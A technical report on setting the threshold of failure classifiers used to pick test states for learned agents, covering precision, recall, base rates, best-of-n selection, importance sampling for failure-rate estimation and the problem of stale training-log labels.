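# Precision and recall in failure discovery: choosing the threshold of a failure classifier for learned agents

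## What a failure classifier flags and what its threshold decides

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a driving policy, a robot controller or a language-model agent that repairs software. To test one, engineers run it from a starting situation and see whether it fails. A failure classifier is a second model that requires fewer resources to run than the agent. It uses only the starting situation to score how likely the agent is to fail there. Testers choose a threshold, run the agent on the situations that score above it, and skip the rest. The threshold determines how many of their runs end in failure and how many of the agent's failures they miss.

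In this report, a "test state" is the agent's starting situation, which the literature also calls an initial condition, scenario or environment configuration. A "failure classifier" is also known as a surrogate model or failure predictor. The contents of a test state depend on the agent. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) test a parking agent whose test states are lists of 24 numbers giving the target bay, the car's heading, which of 20 bays are occupied, and the car's starting coordinates. Their driving agent's test state is a road, written as twelve commands, each with a value. A language-model agent's test state is a task, such as an issue report together with the code repository, the available tools and the criterion for success.

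### Why testers screen

Running an agent takes far more time or money than scoring a test state with a classifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, note that a single test of a simulated driver or robot can take tens of seconds, while their classifier scores a test state in about a millisecond. Running the test therefore takes at least ten thousand times as long, and the gap is wider when the test needs a physical robot or a person in the driver's seat. For language-model agents, the main burden is the money each run costs. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, put the cost of running one agent, built on GPT 5.2 Codex, on the 500 software-repair tasks of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark at $225. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in its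 comparison. Developers pay this again whenever they change the model, the prompt or the tools and want to check for new failures.

A tester who picks states at random will spend most of the testing budget on runs in which the agent succeeds. Xu and colleagues re-ran three trained agents and found that the parking agent failed in 1.4% of test states, a simulated humanoid in 6.6% and a driving agent in 12.8%. Failure rates can be far lower. The humanoid agent tested in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) fell once in about 110,000 episodes. In 50 random runs of the parking agent, Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.5 failures that were not already in the training log. When they ranked 3,000 candidates by the averaged scores of ten classifiers and ran the top 50, they found an average of 6.6.

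### From candidate state to observed outcome

The tester starts with a pool of candidate test states, drawn from a generator or taken from an existing benchmark. The classifier scores each candidate, and the tester flags those that score above the threshold. The tester then runs the agent on the flagged states and records what happens, because a flag is only a prediction and the run is needed to show whether the agent fails.

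Testers compute their scores in different ways. The most common classifier is a small neural network trained on the agent's own training log, where each episode pairs a test state with a pass or a fail. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) uses such a network in its tool, Indago. DreamTest instead uses the log to learn a model of how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond, then simulates several episodes from the test state with that model, without running the real simulator. At each step, the model estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. An episode's score is the product of these two probabilities, summed over all steps, and the test state's score is the average over the episodes. Asgari and colleagues cannot look inside proprietary agents, so they ask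 a separate language model to read each task and rate its difficulty from 1 to 4.

These scores need not be probabilities, even when they lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues oversample failures during training, which distorts the scores, and they use the scores only to rank test states. For the driving agent, the simulated car sometimes carries on past the point where the real one has crashed, which pushes scores towards zero but can leave their order intact. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning. It might flag half the pool with one classifier and nothing with another that ranks states equally well.

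A smaller problem is that a coarse score, such as a rating from 1 to 4, gives the tester few places to put a threshold, because all tasks with the same rating are selected or left out together. Asgari and colleagues need exactly 100 of the 500 tasks, so they break ties by the order in which the benchmark happens to list them.

The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Some simulators give different results when the same test state runs twice, so Biagiola and Tonella ran each such state ten times and counted it as failing if more than half of the runs failed. The tester has to keep the same rule throughout because every count below depends on it.

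### Flags before a run, alarms during one

A failure classifier raises a flag before the agent takes its first step. Much recent work on language-model agents instead concerns alarms raised during a run, when a monitor uses the agent's actions so far to predict that it will fail. *EarlyEval* is in this second group and cuts the cost of a benchmark by predicting outcomes before runs end. Flags and alarms are easy to confuse because both come with a score and a threshold, and papers describe both as failure prediction.

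*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to separate task difficulty from run-level failure. An agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second only once. A predictor that never looks at a run gives every attempt at the first task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The usual metric for such predictors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. This predictor gets 0.9 over all twenty runs but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score.

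In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC compared runs of different tasks or different agents. A predictor given only each task's difficulty reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.945 but stayed at 0.5 within a task. Monitors that used the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. In the replay experiments, stopping runs early was worthwhile only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

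This result is discouraging for alarms but fairly encouraging for flags, because a tester choosing what to run wants to know which test states are hard for the agent, and that part of the signal seems to be real. A flag still can't predict which attempt will fail. If the agent solves a task nine times out of ten, no score given in advance will pick out the one failure. A high AUROC in a paper on monitors also isn't evidence that anyone can catch a failing run in progress. Deciding when to interrupt a run is a separate problem with its own trade-offs, and choosing test states requires only flags.

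### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a tester has 100,000 test states, and the agent fails in 200 of them. A failure classifier has scored every state, and the tester is considering three thresholds. The strict threshold flags 150 states, of which 60 are failures. The middle one flags 1,000, of which 120 are failures. The loose one flags 5,000, of which 180 are failures.

Each test state falls into one of four groups. A flagged state is a true positive if the agent fails in it and a false positive if the agent succeeds, which wastes a run. An unflagged state, which the tester skips, is a false negative, or missed failure, if the agent would have failed in it and a true negative if the agent would have succeeded.

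Four ratios follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged states in which the agent truly fails: true positives divided by all flagged states.
- Recall is the share of all failing states that the tester flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless states that the tester flags anyway: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
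- The base rate is the share of all test states in which the agent fails, whatever the classifier does. Here it is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%.

| Threshold | Flagged | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 150 | 60 | 90 | 140 | 99,710 | 40% | 30% | 0.09% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 80 | 98,920 | 12% | 60% | 0.88% |
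| Loose | 5,000 | 180 | 4,820 | 20 | 94,980 | 3.6% | 90% | 4.8% |
| Flag everything | 100,000 | 200 | 99,800 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

Random testing finds failures at the base rate, so 1,000 random runs would find about two, compared with 120 at the middle threshold. With only 150 random runs, the tester has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If a run takes thirty seconds, running all 100,000 states one after another would take about 35 days, while scoring them at a millisecond each takes under two minutes. Running only the flagged states would then take 75 minutes at the strict threshold, a little over eight hours at the middle one and nearly 42 hours at the loose one.

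Accuracy, the share of states that the classifier gets right, is useless here. A classifier that never flags anything finds no failures, yet it gets 99.8% of the states right, slightly more than the 99.77% that this classifier gets right at the strict threshold.

In practice, no tester has all the counts in this table. Running the flagged states reveals the true and false positives, which give the precision. But a tester who runs only those states can't tell how many of the unflagged states are false negatives and how many are true negatives. Recall depends on the number of false negatives, so the tester can't calculate it.

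### Why rare failures drag precision down

At the middle threshold, 88% of the flagged states are harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 0.88%. A short derivation shows why both numbers are correct.

Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, and let there be N test states. The agent fails in bN of them, and the tester flags a share R of those, which makes bRN true positives. The agent succeeds in the other (1 − b)N states, and the tester flags a share F of those, which makes (1 − b)FN false positives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both. N cancels, and what remains is

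precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

At the middle threshold, true positives make up 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 of all states, and flagged states make up 0.0012 + 0.998 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.01, so precision is about 12%. Harmless states outnumber failing ones by 499 to 1, so flagging just 0.88% of them produces about seven times as many false positives as true positives.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing true positives by false positives gives

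precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × R / F.

The first factor on the right depends on the agent and the pool of test states. The second measures how much more readily the classifier flags a failing state than a harmless one, and at the middle threshold it is about 68. If only the base rate changes, precision is 12% at the example's 0.2%, and would be 49% at the parking agent's 1.4% and 91% at the 12.8% of the driving agent of Xu and colleagues. At one failure in 110,000 states, about one flagged state in 1,600 would fail. Real classifiers do not keep the same R and F from one agent to another, so these figures show only the effect of the base rate. That effect is large enough that a precision quoted without its base rate is of little use to a reader. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give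 the rarity of failures as the reason why high precision and high recall are so hard to get together.

The invented classifier outperforms the best one that Xu and colleagues tried. When they ran the top 50 of 3,000 parking states, they found 6.6 new failures, a precision of about 13%. If the pool failed at the usual 1.4%, it held around 42 failures, so recall was near 16%. Those figures give a ratio R / F of about 11, compared with 68 for the invented classifier.

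Language-model agents, by contrast, fail often on hard benchmarks. Asgari and colleagues tested GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection of software tasks, and it failed on 64.5% of randomly chosen tasks. Choosing a fifth of the tasks by rated difficulty raised that to 91.7%, but this precision is high mostly because the base rate is high. Recall was low. Taking the random figure as the base rate, a fifth of the tasks could contain at most 31% of the failures even if every one of them failed, and the chosen tasks contained about 28%. On SWE-bench Verified, 27.4% of random tasks and 53.0% of the chosen fifth failed, which gives a recall of about 39%. Where failures are common, a tester hardly needs a classifier to find some, and the number of runs limits how many they can find.

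### What moving the threshold can and cannot do

Lowering the threshold adds flagged states and never removes any. Every failing state that was flagged before is still flagged, and the total number of failing states does not change, so recall rises or stays the same.

Precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered, though this is not guaranteed. Moving from the strict to the middle threshold flags 850 more states, of which 60 fail. The marginal precision of this step, meaning the share of failures among the newly flagged states, is 7.1%. Moving to the loose threshold flags another 4,000 states with 60 more failures, a marginal precision of 1.5%. The overall precision at the new threshold is the average of the old precision and the marginal precision, weighted by the number of states in each group, so it falls whenever the newly flagged states fail less often than those already flagged.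 This is normal when a classifier ranks states sensibly, and Yang and colleagues correspondingly saw precision rise when they raised their threshold. Exceptions come from noise or from a classifier that gives its highest scores to harmless states. If the ten highest-scoring states are all harmless, precision starts at zero and rises once the threshold is low enough to flag a failure.

Overall precision can hide how few failures the last runs found. At the loose threshold, overall precision is 3.6%, but the final 4,000 runs found failures at less than half that rate. These 4,000 runs found only as many failures as the first 150.

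Precision times the number of flagged states equals recall times the number of failing states, because both products equal the number of true positives. Precision and recall therefore rise and fall together when the number of flagged states is fixed. They trade off only when the tester flags more or fewer states, which is the only effect of moving a threshold.

A better classifier can improve both precision and recall. Suppose a second classifier also flags 1,000 of the 100,000 states but catches 160 failures where the first caught 120. Precision rises from 12% to 16% and recall from 60% to 80%. The first classifier could also reach 80% recall, but only with a lower threshold, which would require more runs and reduce precision below 12%.

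Xu and colleagues measured improvements of this sort by averaging precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would get about the base rate. On the parking agent, DreamTest scored 0.120 and the best of five earlier classifiers scored 0.061. The figures were 0.422 and 0.304 on the driving agent, and 0.198 and 0.177 on the humanoid, where the gap is small enough that chance could explain it. The average can rise even if precision falls at some levels of recall, so a higher average does not guarantee an improvement at the one threshold a tester will use.

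Much of the gain came from the simulated episodes. When Xu and colleagues kept the same trained model but scored each road without simulating the drive, the figure for the driving agent dropped from 0.393 to 0.177. The starting figure is slightly different here because they ran this comparison on the outcomes recorded during training. For the humanoid, the figure barely changed, probably because the robot's initial pose largely determines whether it falls. For the driving agent, the weaker scores lacked information about what happens after the start, and changing the threshold could not have recovered it.

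## Deciding what the tests must deliver

Which of the three thresholds in the example is best depends on why the tester wants the failures. The strict threshold yields 60 failures in 150 runs, which is plenty to prove that the agent can fail but of little help in estimating how often it fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three goals of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The second goal is a version of the first that favors common situations, so the two can be counted as one purpose. Testers of learned agents often want something not on the list, either many failures to use for repair or at least one failure of every kind. That makes four purposes: finding one failure, finding many failures, finding every kind of failure, and estimating the failure rate.

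### Finding one failure

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind started the line of work that led to Indago and DreamTest. They worried that developers would test an agent at random, see nothing go wrong and release it. Their simulated humanoid, which has to stay on its feet, fell so rarely that a tester would need over 300,000 random episodes, more than it took to train the agent, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

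Uesato and colleagues' failure classifier, which they call a failure probability predictor, estimates f\*(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts in state x. The agent can fail on one run from a state and succeed on another, so someone who knew f\* exactly would find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the agent from the state with the highest f\*. But a tester has only a learned approximation, f, which may be wrong about the state it scores highest. Uesato and colleagues therefore draw n states at random, run the agent from the one that scores highest, and draw n new states if the agent succeeds.

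Training the classifier was harder because such a reliable agent produces almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the agent, which fail more often. For each training episode, they used the starting state, the outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent's actions contained. They discarded episodes from the start of training, when the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000 for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

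They explain why this can work with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product, g(x) × h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the state and h the weakness of the agent version θ. If an early version fails a hundred times as often as the final one, the classifier has a hundred times as many failures to train on and learns g that much faster. It will probably get h wrong for the final version, but h multiplies every score by the same number, so the error doesn't change the ranking, which is all that choosing the best of n requires. The method breaks down if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions never did.

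Uesato and colleagues tested five driving agents and five humanoid agents. A driving state is a track described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. A humanoid state is a standing pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The table gives the expected number of episodes until a failure for the median agent in each group.

| Agent | Random states | Smaller n | Main experiment | Larger n |
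|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 23 (n = 100) | 5 (n = 1,000) | 3 (n = 10,000) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 173 (n = 1,000) | 33 (n = 10,000) | 11 (n = 100,000) |

In the main experiment, finding a driving failure took 1.1 minutes with the classifier-guided search and 2.7 hours with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 6 minutes and 77 hours, respectively. Even including the time to train the classifier, the guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

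An approach that takes less effort is to re-run the finished agent on the states where it failed during training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. One of the five agents had learned to handle all of those states, so the method found no failures for it, even though it still failed in other states.

### Why the best of n works like a threshold

Picking the highest-scoring of n sampled states works roughly like setting a threshold near the top 1/n of scores, even though no threshold is set explicitly. Let u be the share of all states that score higher than the one picked. For u to exceed t, all n draws must miss the top share t, which happens with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The average of u is therefore 1/(n + 1). The pick lies in the top 1/n of scores about 63% of the time and in the top 3/n about 95% of the time.

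In the invented example, picking the best of 100 states corresponds to the middle threshold, which flags 1% of the states. If failures are spread evenly between one threshold and the next, about 9.6% of the picks fail. This is a little below the middle threshold's precision of 12% because some picks score below that threshold. With the best of 1,000, about one pick in three fails.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of recall for the published results. An expected wait of five episodes means a precision of 20%. For the driving agent, n = 1,000 flags about 0.1% of states, roughly the base rate, so recall is also about 20%. Raising n to 10,000 lifts precision to 33% but cuts recall to about 3%. For the humanoid, raising n from 10,000 to 100,000 lifts precision from 3% to 9% but cuts recall from about a third to a tenth. A tester who needs only one failure should always choose the higher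 precision, since missed failures don't matter once the search has ended.

### Collecting many failures

Developers who want to repair an agent need more than one example of failure. Uesato and colleagues suggest feeding the failing states back into training, which requires a steady supply of them. The measure of success is then yield, the number of failures found per test. The classifier must therefore be precise across all the tests the tester can run, not just on its ten top-ranked states.

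Biagiola and Tonella applied this preference when choosing a classifier for Indago. Among the candidates with at least 10% recall, they took the one with the highest precision, accepting some missed failures to keep false positives few. The floor on recall is needed because a classifier that correctly flags a single state and nothing else has perfect precision but is almost useless. The chosen classifiers reached 24% precision and 17% recall for parking, 62% and 48% for the humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. Those figures come from held-out episodes of the training log, which include failures of weaker versions of the agent, so they do not measure the yield a tester would get from the finished agent.

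Biagiola and Tonella then replaced the best-of-n method with a search. Indago starts from a state, often one where the agent failed during training, and changes it step by step to raise the classifier's score. With the same computing time per state (5 seconds for parking and the humanoid, 30 for driving), it found 50% more failures overall than best-of-n.

Searching for high scores can also turn up the same failure many times. Xu and colleagues therefore do not count exact repeats of failures already in the log. By that count, the best combination of DreamTest and a search method found 29% more failures than the best earlier combination for parking, 22% more for the humanoid and 79% more for driving. Near-copies still count, so a state with the car a centimetre further left is a new failure even though a developer would learn nothing new from it.

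### Finding every kind of failure

A tester who wants to find every kind of failure has to care about the failures the classifier misses. Methods that search for individual failures are badly suited to finding every kind. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that they tend to find only one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

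Most of a language model's failures on a problem can come from a single fault. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 variants of each. On one problem, about juggling balls, roughly 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A classifier trained on these errors would quickly learn to flag 2/7, with high precision and about 82% recall. A tester who ran only the flagged variants would find that one fault repeatedly and miss all the others, which would be in the remaining 18% of errors.

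This purpose therefore requires coverage as well as high recall. Coverage is the share of kinds or regions in which the tests have found at least one failure. At the loose threshold of the invented example, the tester catches 180 of 200 failures, but the missing 20 may be the only cases of some dangerous kind. A tester with much lower recall could, by chance, catch one case of every kind. Bartlett and colleagues pursue coverage by making the search reward states that differ from one another as well as states with high scores. This lowers the yield somewhat whenever the most varied states are not the highest-scoring ones, and a tester with this purpose should accept that.

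### Estimating the failure rate

A company deciding whether to release an agent may care less about individual failures than about how often the agent will fail. A hard threshold gives a wrong estimate of that rate, and more runs do not correct it.

Suppose the tester runs all 1,000 states above the middle threshold and sees 120 failures. The 12% failure rate among these states overstates the overall rate, because the tester picked them for being risky. Multiplying it by the share of states flagged, 1%, gives 0.12%, which understates the true rate of 0.2% because it omits the 80 failures below the threshold. None of this gap is sampling error, since the tester ran every flagged state.

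The general result takes one line. Let p(x) be the probability that state x comes up in normal use and q(x) the probability that the tester draws it. To correct for drawing risky states too often, the tester multiplies each observed failure by the weight p(x)/q(x). If only flagged states can be drawn, the expected result is

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × f\*(x) = Σ p(x) f\*(x), summed over flagged states only.

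That sum includes only failures that score above the threshold, so it equals recall times the true failure rate. The strict threshold would give 0.06% and the loose one 0.18%. Dividing by recall would correct the estimate, but the tester does not know the recall.

Uesato and colleagues avoid the hard cut with importance sampling, a standard technique that draws risky states more often and then weights the results to undo the imbalance. Their procedure has four steps:

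1. Draw a state x from the distribution of normal use and compute its score f(x).
2. Accept it for testing with probability f(x) to the power α, and otherwise discard it without running the agent.
3. Run the agent on each accepted state. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of f(x)^α over a large sample of states that need only scores.

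If a state has a one in a hundred chance of acceptance, a failure there adds 100 to the total because it has to stand for a hundred similar states. The estimate is correct on average as long as the classifier gives a score above zero to every state where the agent can fail, though a poor classifier makes it noisier.

The exponent α controls how strongly the draws favour high scores. At α = 0 the method is plain random testing. Uesato and colleagues prove that α = 1/2 is best when f is exact. The noise depends on the sum of p(x)²f\*(x)/q(x), which, for a fixed total of q, is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) times the square root of f\*(x). They suggest that a larger α may work better if the classifier overestimates the risk, and a smaller α if it underestimates the risk.

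The evaluation counted how many episodes the method needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Driving took 750 episodes, against 11,000 with random testing, and the humanoid took 15,000, against 510,000. The method reduced the number of episodes by factors of about 14 and 34, far less than the factors of 198 and 3,100 when the goal was to find one failure. For the humanoid, finding one fall takes about 33 episodes, while roughly estimating how often it falls takes 15,000.

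Failure rates also let a developer choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoids saved at different points in training and found that later versions were not always safer. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Importance sampling led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

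In the invented example, suppose each state's score equals the share of failures in its band: 40% above the strict threshold, 7.1% between strict and middle, 1.5% between middle and loose, and 0.02% below loose. With α = 1/2, about 63% of the runs go to states below the loose threshold. A thousand runs then find about 28 failures, whereas running the 1,000 states above the middle threshold finds 120. But the estimated failure rate centres on the true 0.2%, with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a thousand random runs.

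### When a failing region scores near zero

Importance sampling is safe only in theory if the classifier is badly wrong about some region. Suppose the invented example is unchanged except that the 95,000 lowest states each get a score of one in a million, with 20 failures still among them. No score is zero, so the estimate is still right on average. But a tester who makes 1,000 runs has only about a 2% chance of hitting one of those 20 failures. In the other 98% of cases, the estimate centres on 0.18%. When the tester does hit one, that failure carries so much weight that the estimate jumps to about 1.1%. A typical tester calculates a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points, less than half of what it was with the original scores, so the estimate looks more precise even though it has become worse.

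Arief, Huang and colleagues prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that this can happen on a much larger scale. They consider a system that fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and a tester who draws values centred on the high side. If the failure limits are 3 and −3, for instance, the true rate is 0.27%, but the tester would draw a value below −3 only about once in a billion runs and so reports about 0.135%. In a related experiment with two failing regions, a sampling method that found only one underestimated the rate by about 50%, while its reported relative error stayed below 5% over most of the range.

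This weakens Uesato and colleagues' argument that their classifier must have covered all the failures because the estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. They could check, since they had measured the true rates with 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester without that check can't treat a steady estimate as evidence that nothing is missing. Their other safeguards are more reliable. A classifier trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and the one they used for the humanoid gives higher scores to states unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures, which at worst doubles the number of runs.

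The usual protection is to draw a fixed share of the states at random, whatever their scores. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that no weight can then exceed one divided by that share. If half the runs are random, a single failure can count at most double. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a mixture of this sort for a Go2 robot that fails so rarely that finding 100 failures would take about 280,000 random runs. Mixing prevents the sudden jumps, but it does little to find the hidden failures. With 500 of 1,000 runs drawn at random, the tester in the invented example has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 20.

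Because the weights have a limit, Dietrich and colleagues can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence. In their test on a braking car, this bound approached the true rate faster than the standard one from random testing. But a tight bound takes many runs. With half the draws random, 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, a single term in their formula adds 1.7 percentage points to the bound, more than eight times the failure rate in the invented example.

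Kim and colleagues use the mixture for language models. They use the failures in each batch to learn which problem variants to draw next, and in their best case needed 156 times fewer model calls than random testing. They found error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two models that would have scored over 99.9% on an ordinary test. But they report results only where they saw enough failures to begin with, so the method is unproven for the rarest failures.

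The same difficulty arises when the rare event is in a language model's output rather than its starting state. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that weights can become extreme and estimates can collapse when the altered model seldom produces some of the original's failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates the failure rate from a model made to fail more often and uses the weighted estimate only as a cross-check. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

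A hard threshold can still work for a tester who will accept an upper bound on the failure rate. Arief and colleagues adjust the threshold until every unflagged state is milder than some state that the system has already survived. If a harsher state is never safer than a milder one, the unflagged states contain no failures, so the failure rate is at most the share of states flagged. That assumption is reasonable for some braking problems, but its meaning is unclear for software tasks, which have no obvious scale from mild to harsh.

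### Matching the threshold to the purpose

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a tester who estimates the failure rate gets the other results too, because the work turns up failures along the way and shows which are most likely. This is true as far as it goes. But in the invented example the runs that gave a sound estimate found 28 failures where the flagged states held 120, so a developer who mainly wants material for repair would be paying heavily for a number. Each purpose makes a different mistake expensive:

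| Purpose | Where to test | Error that costs most |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | The very top of the ranking, for example the best of n | False positives among the highest-scoring states, which delay the first failure |
| Many failures | The highest-scoring states, as far down as the runs allow | False positives anywhere among the flagged states, each of which wastes a run |
| Every kind of failure | Above a low threshold, with some runs below it | Missed failures that are the only ones of their kind |
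| The failure rate | Everywhere, with more draws where scores are high and weights to correct for it | A failing region with scores near zero, which lowers the estimate without any warning |

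## Getting labels and scores on which a threshold can be set

To compare thresholds, a tester needs test states with known outcomes, each labeled pass or fail. Testers use these labels first to train the classifier and then to count how many failures lie above each candidate threshold. Fairly poor labels are good enough for training if the classifier still learns to rank states in roughly the right order, but counting requires accurate labels because every wrong one directly affects the measured precision and recall.

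### Where labels come from

The easiest labels to get come from the agent's own training log, because they need no new runs. Biagiola and Tonella describe why these labels are misleading. The earliest failures come from an agent that acts almost at random, so they are weak evidence of which states are hard. Later in training, the algorithm still adds random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries new behaviour, and this noise causes some failures. The agent may also fail in a state that it later learns to handle.

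Biagiola and Tonella dealt with the first problem by discarding the start of the log. They tried nine cut-offs between 5% and 80%. The best classifiers came from dropping the first 50% of the log for parking, 30% for driving and 10% for the humanoid, so a tester can't just copy the figure from another agent. Discarding episodes also discards failures, and with the first 30% gone, each log held only 194 to 270 of them.

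Uesato and colleagues expect a classifier trained on weaker agents to overestimate the chance of failure. This matters when the threshold is a probability. A tester who runs every state with an estimated chance of failure above 5% will flag many states whose true chance is lower.

Testers without access to the log can take labels from a similar agent, but this can worsen the ranking itself. In a navigation game, Yang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the tested agent's own labels had an average precision of 0.668, while classifiers trained on labels from two other agents had 0.119 and 0.306. The figures were 0.151 against 0.081 and 0.074 in a pursuit game, and 0.214 against 0.182 and 0.123 for a two-legged walker.

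Fresh runs of the final agent give the right labels, but each run requires a full test, and runs from random states rarely end in failure. Testers therefore tend to collect fresh labels from flagged states, which makes failures look far too common. Yang and colleagues correct for this with importance-sampling weights. If a tester draws 20% of a sample at random from all states and the other 80% from the 1% of states above the middle threshold, each flagged state counts as about 1/80 of a state and each unflagged one as five.

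The correction does not always help. With Yang and colleagues' preferred settings, it raised average precision from 0.509 to 0.658 in the navigation game and made almost no difference for the walker. With a much lower threshold in the navigation game, it reduced average precision from 0.566 to 0.481.

When a log contains very few failures, a tester can label how close each run came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella did this for agents trained on easier tasks, whose logs contained only 17 failures for parking and 13 for driving. They used episode length for parking and the car's greatest distance from the centre of the road for driving. A model trained on such labels helped find more failures than a pass-or-fail classifier on two of the three tasks. Xu and colleagues, whose logs contained between 132 and 836 failures, found that such a model ranked states worse than the pass-or-fail classifier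 on every task. Near-failure labels seem worth using mainly when real failures are very scarce. A threshold on these labels is a length of time or a distance, so the tester still has to find out how often the agent fails beyond it.

### Rerunning the logged states

Earlier evaluations of failure classifiers treated the logged labels as the truth. Xu and colleagues checked them by running the final agent again on states from the log:

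| Task | States rerun | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate after rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

Only 2.0% of the parking labels changed, but the log held few failures, and about 60% of those became passes. The share was similar for the humanoid and about 38% for driving. The log also recorded passes for roughly 30% of the states where the final parking agent failed. That share was 57% for the humanoid and 44% for driving. The humanoid's failure rate barely changed, even though more than half of the failing states were different.

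Biagiola and Tonella saw the same problem when they replayed logged failures with the agents they had trained on easier tasks. The parking and humanoid agents each failed in about one of 100 replayed states, no more often than in random states.

The new labels also changed the average precision of Xu and colleagues' own classifier, most of all for parking, where it fell from 0.156 to 0.120. The classifier still ranked first on all three tasks with either set of labels. Stale labels were therefore good enough to pick the best classifier but not to predict reliably how many flagged states would fail.

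### How stale labels distort precision and recall

Suppose the log in the invented example lists 360 failures, and the final agent fails in 200 states, 140 of which are among those 360. The agent has learned to handle the other 220 logged failures, and the log records 60 of its current failures as passes. These proportions are close to those for parking.

At the middle threshold, the tester flags 1,000 states, including 100 of the shared failures, 140 of the outdated ones and 20 of those that the log lists as passes.

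| | Measured with the log | True for the final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the pool | 360 | 200 |
| Failures among the flagged states | 240 | 120 |
| Precision | 24% | 12% |
| Recall | 67% | 60% |

A tester who wanted at least 20% precision would accept this threshold and get 12%. Measured precision can also be too low. This could have happened with the driving agent, which failed more often on the rerun than in the log.

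When labels come from another version of the agent, measured precision is usually less reliable than measured recall. In Uesato and colleagues' simplified case, the probability of failure is the state's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. Labels from a version that fails twice as often as the tested agent then give twice the true precision at every threshold. Measured recall is still correct, because the tested agent has half as many failures both above and below the threshold. Recall is wrong when the agent's failures move to different states, as some did in all three of Xu and colleagues' tasks.

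A tester can check precision without rerunning the whole log. In a random sample of 100 states from above the middle threshold, the tester would expect 24 failures if the log were right and 12 if it were as stale as this one. Finding only 12 would rule out a precision of 24% with reasonable confidence. The failures found also count as discoveries, so little of the testing effort is wasted. Checking recall takes many more runs, because the tester has to look for failures among the unflagged states too.

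### Agents that fail only sometimes

Some labels change because of chance in the simulator or the agent rather than because of training. Runs from the same state can then end differently, so the tester needs a cut-off to turn the state's failure frequency into a label.

For the humanoid and driving simulators, Biagiola and Tonella label a state a failure if the agent fails in more than half of ten runs. This rule suits a tester who wants failures that a developer can reproduce, but it is a poor rule for accidents that are rare and serious. A state in which the agent fails 20% of the time would pass more than 99% of the time. If a single failure in ten runs were enough for a failure label, the tester would catch that state 89% of the time.

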